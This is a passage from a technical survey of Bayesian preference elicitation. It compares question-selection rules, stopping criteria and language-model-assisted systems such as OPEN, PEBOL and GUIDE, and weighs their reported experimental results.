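Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole interview as one decision problem. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system has two kinds of action. It can ask a question, which has a cost and returns a possibly mistaken answer, or it can recommend an option, which ends the process and pays the option's expected utility. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of holding some belief about the user is the larger of

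- the expected utility of the best option now, and
- for the best question, −cost + Σ P(answer) × value of the belief after that answer.

The second line depends on the value of later beliefs, so it accounts for every question that might follow. Comparing the two lines also gives the stopping rule, since the system stops when the first is larger.

In Boutilier's example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility .9 to 1) and cares little for the other four (0 to .1), but the system doesn't know which pair the user loves. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, while a seventh decision guarantees a seventh, safe outcome worth .7 to .8. If the system learns that the user loves a particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth about .725, less than the .75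 expected from the safe one. No single question can change the recommendation, so the greedy rule of Chajewska and colleagues asks nothing and recommends the safe decision. Yet with accurate answers, two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and raise the expected utility to .95, which is well above .75 even after Boutilier's deduction of .02 per question.

Decision information gain would also have found these questions. The six risky decisions are equally likely to be the best, so the decision entropy is 2.58 bits, and asking about any of the six outcomes removes 0.92 bits on average.

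The POMDP is hard to solve because a belief is a distribution over a continuous space, so a table can't list the value of every belief. Boutilier fitted quadratic functions to the values instead. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the training took 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer, but choosing a question afterwards took only hundredths of a second. The fit was too loose to be reliable. Boutilier reports that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and in the seven-outcome example it sometimes kept asking about one outcome when it already had enough information to recommend the best decision.

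Wang and colleagues avoid computing the value of every belief in advance. Their program plans afresh before each question, using *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a tree of possible question sequences by repeating four steps:

1. It walks down the tree, preferring questions with a high average reward so far but adding a bonus for questions it has rarely tried.
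2. It adds a new question at the end of the path.
3. It fills up the rest of the interview with random questions and simulates the user's answers.
4. It credits the result to every question on the path.

When it runs out of computing time, it asks the first question with the highest average reward, waits for the real answer and starts again.

The reward is how much the variance of the posterior over the preference model falls over a fixed number of questions. The method therefore plans far ahead, but to learn about the user's preferences in general, including those that don't affect the choice. The interview ends only when it reaches its fixed length.

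Wang and colleagues compared it with six other methods on simulated problems with 6 to 10 options and 2 to 5 dimensions. It left the least uncertainty after two, four, six and eight questions, whether they measured variance, uncertainty about pairs of options or uncertainty about the ranking. Its lead grew with the number of questions in most settings, as one would expect if the lead came from planning ahead. They did not measure the quality of the recommended option, so the results don't show how much a shopper would gain. The results also don't show what the same search would achieve if its reward were lower regret.

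### How bad can greedy selection be?

Since exact planning is rarely feasible, theorists have asked how many more questions a greedy rule can need than the best possible policy. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) studies this for the case where many hypotheses lead to the same decision. In the laptop example, each of the four sets of weights is a hypothesis. W1 and W2 form one class because both make A the best option, and W3 and W4 form the other. The interview ends when all the remaining hypotheses are in one class.

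The standard greedy rule, *generalised binary search*, selects the question that eliminates the most probability on average. It works well when every hypothesis has its own best option and users make no mistakes. When hypotheses share best options, it can use far more questions than necessary. Suppose there are n equally likely types of user, all but the last type want the same option, and each question asks whether the user belongs to one particular type. One question about the last type is enough to determine the best option. But every question eliminates the same probability on average, so generalised binary search has no basis for choosing that one first and may use n/2 questions on average.

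Scoring questions by the decision solves that problem, but Golovin and colleagues constructed another where this scoring also fails. Suppose 1,024 options are equally likely to be the best, and each is labelled with a different ten-digit binary number. Each of ten questions asks for one digit of the user's favourite, but half of the users are contrary and always give the opposite digit. An eleventh question reveals whether the user is contrary. The eleven answers together identify the favourite, but any one of them alone leaves all 1,024 options equally likely, so every question starts with a decision information gain of zero.

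The user can also answer questions such as "Is it option 37?" These have a tiny positive gain, so the greedy rule asks them one after another and needs about 512 on average. A rule that scores questions by the probability of choosing correctly does the same. The proof shows that, with n hypotheses, a greedy rule can need at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many questions as the optimal strategy, or about 47 times as many here. This holds for every greedy rule that scores questions only by how the answer changes the decision distribution, so using another measure of uncertainty about the best option would not help.

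The example is contrived, since shoppers don't answer in code. It shows that the definition of decision information gain allows such failures, but not that they are common.

Golovin and colleagues' alternative is EC² (*equivalence class edge cutting*). It draws a line between every two hypotheses with different best options and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. EC² selects the question expected to cut the most weight.

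With the original laptop prior and error-free answers, the four lines have a total weight of .1875. "Price or speed?" cuts all of them. "Battery or screen?" has no decision information gain, but it cuts three lines, with a weight of .141, because it eliminates one hypothesis from each class. EC² therefore scores a question above zero for eliminating hypotheses even when the odds on the options stay the same. This protects it in the example with the contrary users. The proof depends on *adaptive submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns. The expected weight that a question cuts can never grow as more answers come in. Decision information gain lacks this property, since the questions about digits are worth nothing by that measure until the system knows whether the user is contrary.

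Mistaken answers weaken the guarantee. Golovin and colleagues treat each combination of weights and mistakes as a separate hypothesis, and the goal becomes making the decision the system would make after asking every question. The bound depends on the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With the four sets of weights and no mistakes, EC² needs at most 5.2 times as many questions as the best policy. If each of the six laptop questions has a 10% chance of error, the factor rises to around 30, which is too loose to be useful for a six-question interview.

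Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, deal with noise more directly. They also show that greedily choosing questions by decision information gain is near-optimal if the answers are independent once the best option is known. Repeated answers to "Price or speed?" meet this condition, because W1 and W2 predict the same answers, and so do W3 and W4. Most sets of questions don't meet it. For example, even if we know that A is best, the answer to "Battery or screen?" tells us something about the answer to "Speed or screen?", because both depend on whether the weights are W1 or W2.

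Their own rule, ECED, reduces the weight of the lines between hypotheses instead of cutting them. If answers are right 90% of the time, a hypothesis that disagrees with the answer counts for .1/.9 = .11 of its previous weight in the score, and one that agrees keeps its full weight. The rule then subtracts a correction so that a question with purely random answers scores zero.

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends EC² to cases where more than one option is good enough. With a tolerance of .2 points, A1 and A2 are both acceptable to anyone who cares mainly about price, so the system can stop after "Price or speed?" without finding out which is better. The method also handles a long chain of options that are each slightly better than the last, because the system never has to merge them. Its rule, *hyperedge cutting*, replaces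 lines between two hypotheses with links between k groups of hypotheses that have no acceptable option in common.

In the table, p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The last column gives the largest possible ratio of the number of questions the rule needs to the number the best policy needs. Both numbers are averages, except for ECED.

| Greedy rule | Conditions | Largest ratio |
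|---|---|---|
| Generalised binary search | No mistakes; every hypothesis has its own best option | ln(1/p) + 1 |
| EC² | No mistakes, or mistakes built into the hypotheses; hypotheses may share a best option | 2 ln(1/p) + 1 |
| Hyperedge cutting | No mistakes; several options may be acceptable | k ln(1/p) + 1 |
| ECED | Two possible answers; independent mistakes at a rate that doesn't depend on the weights | Grows with powers of logarithms, compared with the worst-case length of a policy held to a stricter error limit |

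The condition on ECED rules out the Bradley-Terry model, in which mistakes become more common as options get closer in value. The guarantees are also loose. With 10,000 equally likely samples, the factor for EC² is 19. They exclude severe failures like the one with the contrary users, but a designer can't use them to determine which rule will be fastest for a particular list of laptops.

Javdani and colleagues simulated people searching among 1,682 films by choosing which of two films was closer to what they had in mind. The program only had to find an acceptable group of films. With eight overlapping groups and each film in two of them, hyperedge cutting needed 6.7 questions on average, a version of EC² needed 8, binary search 8.5 and one-step value of information 10.3. With twelve groups and each film in four, hyperedge cutting needed 5.3 and value of information 8.8. But hyperedge cutting's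 computing time rose from 0.03 seconds to almost two minutes as the groups overlapped more.

In a second test, a robot had to locate a button by touch before pressing it. Value of information did as well as hyperedge cutting, probably because two or three touches were usually enough, and looking only one step ahead matters less in a short search.

Golovin and colleagues compared information gain with value of information in a problem with noisy answers. Their program asked a simulated person to choose between lotteries, and used the choices to work out which of four economic theories best described that person. Choosing questions by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, while value of information did significantly worse than random. A fast approximation to EC² did better still. The approximation scores each question by how much it is expected to raise the sum of the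 theories' squared probabilities. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. The approximation uses only the probabilities of the possible conclusions, so it is one of the rules that can fail in the example with the contrary users, but it worked well here.

### Four ways to decide when to stop

A system can stop when the decision entropy falls below a threshold. This needs no scale for utility, and it limits the probability of a wrong choice, but it ignores how much a wrong choice would cost. It can also stop when the expected regret falls below a threshold, as in Chajewska and colleagues' program for prenatal testing. The two rules can give opposite verdicts:

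| Situation | Decision entropy | Expected regret | Stop below .5 bits? | Stop below .15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, 90% sure of price | .469 bits | .18 | Stop | Continue |
| A1 or A2, after "price" | 1 bit | .10 | Continue | Stop |

The regret rule makes the right decision for a shopper in both cases, provided that the utilities are on a meaningful scale. But neither threshold accounts for whether the remaining questions could help. If the user's answers are too noisy, or no available question separates the leading options, the system will keep asking without getting any closer to the threshold.

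Setting a cost for each question solves this problem. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) applies the same principle to costly tests in general, which is to decide with incomplete information once another test would add less reward than it costs. Test results often overlap, so later tests tend to add less. The rule works only if the system looks far enough ahead, because a one-step version would never start the interview about laptops A and B. Someone must also decide how many points of utility a minute of the user's time is worth. Boutilier used costs of .01, .02 and .08 on a scale from 0 to 1 in different examples, without deriving them from anything about users.

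Asking a fixed number of questions is the simplest rule, and the user knows in advance how long the interview will take. However, users whose choice is obvious get too many questions, and users whose choice is close get too few. A fixed number is most useful as a cap on one of the other rules.

### ALEC

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek combine a loss tolerance with a cap. Their method, ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons), estimates a priority for each option from the user's ratio judgements, such as "three times as good", without using a score matrix. The priorities sum to one.

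The interview begins with n comparisons for n options. As before, ALEC then asks for a comparison between the current leader and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. Once the leader has been compared with every other option, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked option and its remaining comparisons.

The stopping rule concerns the *relative loss*, which is the gap between the priorities of the best option and the recommended one, as a share of the best option's priority. For every rival, ALEC calculates the posterior probability that the rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance, then adds up these probabilities:

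bound = Σ F(−(estimated lead + d) / (s√R))

The lead is the difference between the logarithms of the two priorities, and d = −ln(1 − tolerance), which is .051 for a tolerance of 5%. The estimate s measures how inconsistent the user's answers have been. R measures how weakly the comparisons so far connect the two options. It is the electrical resistance between them if every comparison is a one-ohm wire, so a direct comparison or several indirect routes make it small. F is the cumulative probability of Student's t-distribution, which allows for s being an estimate.

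The sum is at least as large as the true posterior probability of exceeding the tolerance, because it counts some cases more than once. ALEC stops when the sum falls to 10% or less. Choosing questions in response to earlier answers does not invalidate the bound, because the only data it depends on are the answers the user has given. However, the bound also depends on the prior for the size of the user's errors.

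Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the method with published comparisons of seven beverages by how much people drink of each. With no tolerance for loss and a more optimistic prior than the one they recommend, the bound was .353 after the first six comparisons and .049 after two more. ALEC could therefore stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons, with water correctly ranked first.

They then ran 1,000 simulated interviews for each of six settings, with a tolerance of 5% and a cap of 2n comparisons beyond the first n:

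| Options | Noise in answers | Additional comparisons (cap) | Saving | Stopped by the bound | Loss above 5% among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .15 | 14.0 (22) | 36% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | .30 | 16.4 (22) | 25% | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | .50 | 18.2 (22) | 17% | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | .15 | 20.2 (30) | 33% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | .30 | 23.7 (30) | 21% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | .50 | 26.6 (30) | 11% | 28% | 9.5% |

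The savings of 11 to 36% exclude the n comparisons at the start. If we include them, the savings are 8 to 24%. With 15 options, ALEC still used at least 35 comparisons on average, which is a lot for someone buying a laptop.

The highest observed failure rate in any setting was 9.5%, just under the nominal 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6% to 13.5%. These rates cover only the interviews that the bound stopped. In the noisiest setting with 15 options, 72% of interviews reached the cap instead, and the system could not assure those users of the nominal 10% rate. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek used a prior that assumed errors half as large, ALEC stopped earlier, and the failure rate with the noisiest answers rose to more than 17%.

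ALEC chose its questions well. With 15 options, it used 45 of the 105 possible comparisons when it ran to the cap, and found the best option in 85.9, 75.2 and 65.2% of interviews at the three noise levels. Asking all 105 gave 85.5, 76.1 and 67.5%. Re-ranking the options after every answer, instead of keeping the first order, raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points after eight additional comparisons.

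The case for the stopping rule is weaker. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also compared it with a fixed budget at least as large as the average number of comparisons it used. With the recommended prior, the stopping rule found the best option significantly more often in one of six settings, and the fixed budget did so in none. The rule's main advantage is that it can show how much confidence a recommendation deserves and whether the questions stopped because of the bound or the cap.

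They also tried a variant that picks the pair expected to most reduce the probability of a wrong choice, which is closer to decision information gain. With 15 options and 15 additional comparisons, it found the best option about one percentage point more often than ALEC at each noise level, but the differences were not statistically significant. On a real set of comparisons of 11 safety indicators, it found the leader in 99.2% of runs after ten additional comparisons, compared with 92.6% for ALEC. Both versions look only one question ahead.

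All these users were simulated, and their answers had independent errors of the same typical size. Real people get tired, stick to earlier numbers and find some comparisons harder than others. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the most important next step is an experiment with people, to find out whether ALEC saves them time and effort as well as questions.

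## Systems that pair the criterion with language models

The methods described so far need a person to compile the score matrix and to turn a pair of dimensions or options into a question that a user can understand. Since 2024, several research groups have given these jobs to a language model, while a separate program tracks the user's preferences and chooses what to ask.

### From documents to a recommendation

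Jain and colleagues' system, Decisive, runs the usual loop of questions and updates and selects each question by decision information gain, but it extracts the score matrix from unstructured documents. For the laptops, these could be product pages and reviews. The matrix is the same for every user, and only the weights differ from one user to another.

A chatbot that reads the same reviews and asks whatever seems sensible has no score matrix or posterior, so it can't calculate decision information gain. The extracted scores may be wrong, but a user who can see the table can tell that laptop A lost because of its 3 for speed.

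Jain and colleagues report that Decisive significantly outperformed general-purpose language models and existing decision-making frameworks, improving decision accuracy by up to 20% over strong baselines. The 20% figure is the best case, not the average, and it measures the whole system. Decisive differs from a general-purpose language model in much more than its choice of questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helps to choose questions to learn about the decision rather than the weights.

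Measuring the effect of the selection rule requires changing that rule and nothing else. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that allows this, because the same model of the user's preferences can work with random questions, questions about the most uncertain criterion, or questions that maximise information gain. With random questions, the system still updates its estimate of the user's preferences after every answer, so any difference in the results must come from the questions.

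### OPEN and the weights

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, an early system of this kind that predicts which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4 proposes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. Each feature's weight has a normal prior centred on zero, which allows for readers who dislike the feature as well as those who like it. The prior is wider for features that GPT-4 ranks higher, because people probably differ more about those.

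Each question offers two options with two features each. For example, a reader might choose between an article about science and politics and one about food and celebrities. Ten features make 45 pairs, which give 990 possible questions. The program selects the question with the largest information gain about the weights under the Bradley-Terry model, and GPT-4 words the question and invents example articles for it. After each answer, the program reweights its samples, fits a normal distribution to them and draws new samples from that distribution, much like Guo and Sanner's moment matching.

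Handa and colleagues tested several versions on about 40 people each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The score measured how much the system's predictions of these choices had improved since the start of the interview, with more credit for early improvement.

In one comparison that changed only the questions, GPT-4 wrote its own pairwise questions using the same ten features, and OPEN's program still made the predictions. The score was lower than with OPEN's questions, which is good evidence that calculating information gain worked better than GPT-4's own judgement. The score also fell when OPEN chose the questions but GPT-4 made the predictions. GPT-4 predicted better from its own open-ended questions than from pairwise ones, but not as well as the complete OPEN system.

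The wording mattered too. Participants who got OPEN's questions as bare lists of features, which they had to interpret themselves, were significantly worse at conveying their preferences, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". When Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings predicted their actual choices poorly, and less well than the weights OPEN had learned.

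This test, like Pallone and colleagues' test with physics papers, uses predictions about arbitrary pairs, so it doesn't show whether the weights would also be the right target if the system had to pick one article from a fixed list.

### PEBOL and beliefs about each item

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that keeps a separate belief about each item's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of using weights. PEBOL first selects an item and has a language model pick out a short phrase that describes it, such as "patriotic" for a film. It then asks whether the user likes films of that kind.

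A second, smaller model estimates how likely each item's description is to imply the stated preference. Suppose the user says yes to restaurants with outdoor seating. Every restaurant starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of .5. If the model estimates a .9 probability that a restaurant's description implies outdoor seating, that restaurant's distribution becomes Beta(1.9, 1.1), with a mean of .63. If the estimate is .1, the distribution becomes Beta(1.1, 1.9), with a mean of .37.

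This works for any list of descriptions, without a score matrix, but it counts every "yes" the same however much the user cares. A shopper who likes both cheap laptops and fast ones will say yes to both. A cheap, slow laptop and a fast, expensive one then each gain from one answer about what they lose from the other, so they end up roughly tied. Only a question that makes the shopper favour price or speed can separate them.

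Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on restaurants, films and recipes, with 100 items in each set and 100 simulated users who each wanted one particular item. They scored each list of ten recommendations by one divided by the position of the item the user wanted, or 0 if it was missing. Random guessing would average .03. After ten questions, PEBOL averaged .27 for restaurants, .18 for films and .17 for recipes. Used alone, GPT-3.5, the model that worded PEBOL's questions, scored .12, .09 and .11, and the newer Gemini Pro scored .17, .15 and .16.

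They also compared five rules for selecting the item to ask about, and these results overlapped considerably. *Thompson sampling* draws a random utility for each item from its distribution and selects the item with the highest draw. It did well on restaurants and films, but three other rules beat it on recipes. One of those asks about the current favourite. Another, which Austin and colleagues call entropy reduction, selects the item with the most uncertain utility. Despite its name, it has little to do with decision entropy, since it may select an item that has no chance of being the best.

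When the language model was not given the phrases it had already used in earlier questions, the score with Thompson sampling fell substantially, from .27 to .16 for restaurants, from .18 to .14 for films and from .13 to .09 for recipes.

### GUIDE and ranking entropy

*GUIDE*, from September 2026, adapts OPEN's method to the choice of an investment portfolio but uses a different entropy. The program represents its posterior by 200 sets of weights, each with a probability, and each set puts all the portfolios in order. *Ranking entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over these orders:

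H(ranking) = −Σ P(ranking) log P(ranking)

where P(ranking) is the total probability of the sets that produce a given order. The program scores a question by the expected fall in this entropy, with the same reweighting method as for decision entropy.

Ranking entropy and decision entropy can lead to different questions. Take the three laptops A, B and C from earlier, where C is cheap and slow with an excellent screen. The order is A > C > B under weights W1, C > A > B under W2, B > A > C under W3 and B > C > A under W4. All four rankings are different, so learning the ranking means learning the weights, and the ranking entropy is 1.811 bits. The decision entropy is only 1.561 bits, because W3 and W4 both put B first.

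| Question | Gain about the best laptop | Gain about the ranking | Gain about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or speed? | .412 | .412 | .412 |
| Battery or screen? | .398 | .531 | .531 |

A system that uses decision entropy asks first about price and speed, while one that uses ranking entropy asks first about the battery and the screen. The extra 0.133 bits are only information about whether someone who wants B would take A or C as a second choice.

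With more options, ranking entropy gets even closer to the entropy of the weights. The GUIDE test used 75 portfolios, so two sets of weights produce the same ranking only if they agree on all 2,775 pairs. At the start of an interview, nearly all of the 200 sets probably produce different rankings. The ranking entropy is then close to its maximum of log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and the score is nearly the same as information gain about the weights. Two investors who agree about the best fifty portfolios but disagree about which is the worst still count as different. The program could get the decision entropy with no extra computation by recording only the first portfolio in each ranking.

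Other recent systems also choose questions to learn about something between the weights and the decision. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers and selects each question by how much it is expected to reveal about their answers to a set of target questions. If the only target question were "Which laptop would you buy?", this would be almost the same as decision information gain. VISTA stops when the best remaining question's score falls below a fixed fraction of the best score at the start.

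*SAILOR* (2026) describes a system that asks for the missing numbers in an optimisation problem. It multiplies the expected fall in a number's entropy by .5 + .5s, where s measures how important the number currently is, from 0 to 1. A question that gains 1 bit about a number with no importance therefore scores .5, and ranks above a question that gains .45 bits about the most important number, which scores at most .45. This weighting protects the system if its estimate of importance is wrong, but it can also waste questions on unimportant numbers.

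### Comparing different kinds of question

GUIDE can ask the investor to choose between two portfolios or to say which of two dimensions matters more. It can also ask about rules that a weight can't express, such as "nothing above 40% risk". A hard rule eliminates portfolios, while a soft rule lowers the probability of the weights that violate it. A language model scores free-text answers on each dimension, and the program treats the scores as evidence about the weights.

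A dimension is a weighted average of measured features, with weights that can be positive or negative. The risk dimension, for example, gives negative weights to volatility and the share of stocks and a positive weight to bonds. The language model can propose new dimensions during the interview, but the program accepts only those that correspond to features of the actual portfolios. The first phase of the interview, *discovery*, is meant to find the dimensions that matter to the investor. The program then compares the other kinds of question by expected information gain and has the language model word only the one with the highest gain.

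The developers found that always taking the largest gain favoured types of question that looked good on paper but often failed to deliver. They therefore adjust the raw scores in several ways:

- A discount for answers that would leave only a few samples with most of the probability. The program multiplies the gain from each answer by the square of the proportion of the effective sample size that would remain.
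- A track record for each type of question. If a question fails to reduce the entropy noticeably, the multiplier for its type moves halfway to zero, and if it succeeds, halfway back to one.
- A bonus or penalty, between .6 and 1.5 times the score, for whether the gain is still rising in the direction the question explores.
- A forced switch when one type has made up at least three quarters of recent questions with hardly any effect, and a lower priority for dimensions whose weights are already well known.

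The discount also penalises informative questions, because an informative answer necessarily concentrates the probability on fewer samples. Suppose two questions each divide the samples evenly. If answers to the first are right 90% of the time, it gains .531 bits and leaves an effective sample size of 61%, so its score falls to .198. If answers to the second are right 75% of the time, it gains .189 bits and leaves 80%, so its score falls only to .121. The first question's score was 2.8 times the second's before the discount and is 1.6 times afterwards. Using more samples would deal with the underlying problem but would not change this discount, which depends only on proportions.

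GUIDE recommends the portfolio with the highest expected utility among those that satisfy the hard rules. It uses entropy only to choose questions and to decide when to stop asking them, which it does once the ranking entropy has stayed low and stable for several turns.

### The investment test

The developers created five simulated investors: an aggressive young one, a balanced one in mid-career, a conservative retiree, one who cares about sustainability and one who wants to invest globally. Each had hidden weights, and a language model played the part in conversation. Every method interviewed each investor 50 times for 15 turns and recommended one of the 75 portfolios after every turn. The table shows the average regret:

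| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, pairwise only | With priors | With priors and discovery | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .678 | .651 | .442 | .444 | .279 | .278 |
| 3 | .541 | .499 | .269 | .281 | .082 | .071 |
| 5 | .560 | .461 | .233 | .237 | .042 | .038 |
| 8 | .519 | .400 | .111 | .126 | .025 | .056 |
| 10 | .457 | .392 | .077 | .085 | .026 | .071 |
| 15 | .455 | .348 | .077 | .081 | .027 | .081 |

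The three middle versions of GUIDE ask only pairwise questions after any discovery phase. "Priors" means starting beliefs taken from a national survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average, and a human developer checks the resulting rules. For example, if investors over 55 mostly have shorter time horizons, a client over 55 starts with a prior that favors a shorter horizon.

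The developers credit the low regret in the early turns to both the priors and the discovery phase. But adding the priors alone did not lower the regret at turn 5, which was .237 with them and .233 without. Nearly all of the improvement came when discovery was added too, which reduced the regret to .042. No version had discovery without priors, so the priors may still help when combined with discovery. The extra types of question lowered the regret only slightly more, to .038.

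Mixing question types did harm after turn 5. Full GUIDE's regret rose from .038 to .081 between turns 5 and 15, while regret fell from .042 to .027 for the version that had priors and discovery but asked only pairwise questions. The increase was clearest for the young investor and the retiree. The developers attribute it to competition between question types. Late in the interview, a type of question that the program hasn't used recently may look informative, but the answer disturbs a posterior that already fits well.

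If the prior and the answer model are right, more answers cannot raise the expected regret over all the users the prior describes. The five invented investors are not a random sample of those users, so regret can rise somewhat even with a correct model. But the pairwise version did not get worse with the same five investors. It seems more likely that the full version handles some answers to the other kinds of question incorrectly. For example, the language model may score a free-text remark too strongly, or a soft rule may carry too large a penalty.

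The track record doesn't reveal such mistakes, because any noticeable fall in entropy counts as a success, and a misunderstood answer can lower entropy sharply while leading the program to the wrong weights. One of the developers' measures of efficiency also leaves out the rebound, since it includes improvement only up to the turn with the lowest regret. In normal use, GUIDE would stop when it detected that progress had levelled off, but the test ran every method to turn 15.

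### What the gap between GUIDE and OPEN measures

At turn 5, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than that of OPEN or PEBOL. This difference can't be credited to ranking entropy, because GUIDE also had different priors, different dimensions, more types of question and a stronger language model. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the versions of OPEN and PEBOL in the test used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

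To measure the value of basing dimensions on real data, the developers compare OPEN with the simplest version of their own system, which has no priors or discovery and asks only pairwise questions. OPEN's regret at turn 15 was .455, against .077 for this version. The dimensions probably explain much of the gap. In this test, OPEN described every portfolio by ten yes-or-no features that a language model had made up. Two portfolios with 60% and 90% in stocks could therefore get identical descriptions, and then no question could tell them apart. However, the two systems also differed in their priors and in the entropy they tried to reduce.

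Every version of GUIDE in the table scores questions by ranking entropy, so the experiment does not test whether another target would have done better. With so many portfolios and so few samples, ranking entropy may have differed little from OPEN's target anyway.

Priors can also differ for reasons unrelated to the questions. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* describes a system that helps users choose a home. It gets its prior from an automated interview with each user and then learns from pairwise comparisons. A fair test of two selection rules must start both from the same prior.

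The developers also had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini interview the investors without GUIDE. GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster than the plain language models for the young investor and the retiree, but was only competitive with them for the other three investors. A good language model asking questions on its own is therefore a harder baseline to beat than OPEN or PEBOL.

### Entropy without weights

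Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, measure uncertainty by repeatedly asking a language model for recommendations at the same point in a conversation. After each turn of a conversation about films, the model writes five lists of five films. A film's probability is its share of the places on these lists, with higher places counting more. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities.

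Even a model that writes the same list five times has an entropy of 2.23 bits, because the list contains five films. If all 25 films are different, the entropy is 4.55 bits, so an entire conversation can reduce it by at most 2.32 bits. The drop was usually much smaller. In 300 conversations between people, the average entropy fell by about 0.04 bits per turn.

A decision distribution describes which option is best for the user, given explicit assumptions about weights and answers, whereas Bai and colleagues' distribution describes how much a language model's output varies across repeated runs. A model that recommends the same five blockbusters to everyone therefore looks completely certain, even if it has no information about the user. The method's advantage is that it needs neither a score matrix nor a record of the right answers.

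Bai and colleagues use the entropy to train a model, not to score questions during a conversation. They take two possible replies by the assistant, simulate the rest of the conversation, and mark the reply that lowers the entropy more as the better one. The model then learns from these pairs. One version of the reward measures the fall in entropy after a single exchange, and the other over the whole conversation.

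In the training examples, the most informative reply is not always a question about tastes. Recommending a few films and asking what the user thinks can also work well. For one request for a comedy, another language model rated two replies .9 and .8 for interactivity, but they reduced the entropy by 1.73 and .73 bits.

For comparison, Bai and colleagues trained the same small model, with one billion parameters, on the reward from an earlier method called CollabLLM. That reward combines whether the assistant recommended the right film with a language model's rating of how interactive it was and a penalty for length. They relabelled the same pairs of replies for each reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The table shows how often the assistant found the right film in simulated conversations based on two public data sets:

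| Training | INSPIRED | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 25.4% |
| CollabLLM reward | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Entropy, one exchange | 27.9% | 31.6% |
| Entropy, whole conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% |

The INSPIRED test set has only 99 conversations, so the best entropy reward's lead over CollabLLM's amounts to about one more film found per run. The lead on ReDial is more convincing, at 2.8 percentage points on 1,036 conversations, or about 29 films. The entropy rewards did better even though only the CollabLLM reward uses the right answers. These results compare entropy with another kind of reward, not different kinds of entropy with each other.

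In *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure entropy across the items in the catalogue. Their system, IDSS, helps people choose a car. A language model turns the user's request into filters, and the program then calculates how much the remaining cars differ on each attribute. If 40% run on petrol, 35% are hybrids and 25% are electric, the entropy for fuel is 1.56 bits. The system asks about the attribute with the highest entropy and makes its recommendations when no attribute's entropy is above 0.3.

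This number equals the decision information gain if each of the N remaining cars is equally likely to be the best one, and users always know and correctly state which fuel their best car uses. The decision entropy is then log₂ N before the question and log₂(pN) after it, where p is the fraction of those cars that use the fuel the user names. The average fall is −Σ p log₂ p, which is the entropy of the attribute.

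The assumptions are hard to accept for many attributes. The remaining cars may come in a dozen colours, which gives colour a high entropy, but the answer is useless if the user doesn't care about colour. Entropy also may not reflect how much numeric values vary. The program divides price, mileage and year into three groups with equal numbers of cars. If it draws these groups from the cars that remain, each attribute always scores about log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, whether the prices differ by $500 or $50,000.

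Tran and colleagues tested IDSS with and without the entropy rule for questions, using 150 simulated shoppers based on real car reviews. The tests covered short and long requests, two ways of ranking the cars, and lists with and without an adjustment for variety. In all eight combinations, the share of the nine recommended cars that suited the shopper was 1.6 to 17.5 percentage points higher with the entropy rule. This consistency is encouraging, though several of the smaller improvements are within the variation between the three runs of each test.

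Some of the improvement may come from avoiding repeated questions rather than from entropy. With short requests, a language model judged 95% of the follow-up questions new when the system used the entropy rule, compared with 60% without it. But the rule also forbids asking about the same attribute twice, and picking unused attributes at random would avoid repetition just as well. With long requests, almost all the questions were new either way and the recommendations still improved, so avoiding repetition can't be the whole explanation. Random questions about unused attributes would have been a useful comparison.

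IDSS also uses the uncertainty that remains after its questions to arrange its recommendations. It groups them in rows by an attribute the user has not specified, such as one row of hybrids and one of electric cars, so that the user can compare them without answering another question. In a pilot, twelve people tried the system with zero, one and two follow-up questions. Nine ranked the recommendations after two questions best, and ten ranked those after no questions worst.

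## Wrong models, noisy answers and unsettled preferences

Decision entropy shows how sure a system is, assuming its scores, additive model, prior and answer model are all correct. If any of them is wrong, the entropy can fall almost to zero while the system recommends the wrong option.

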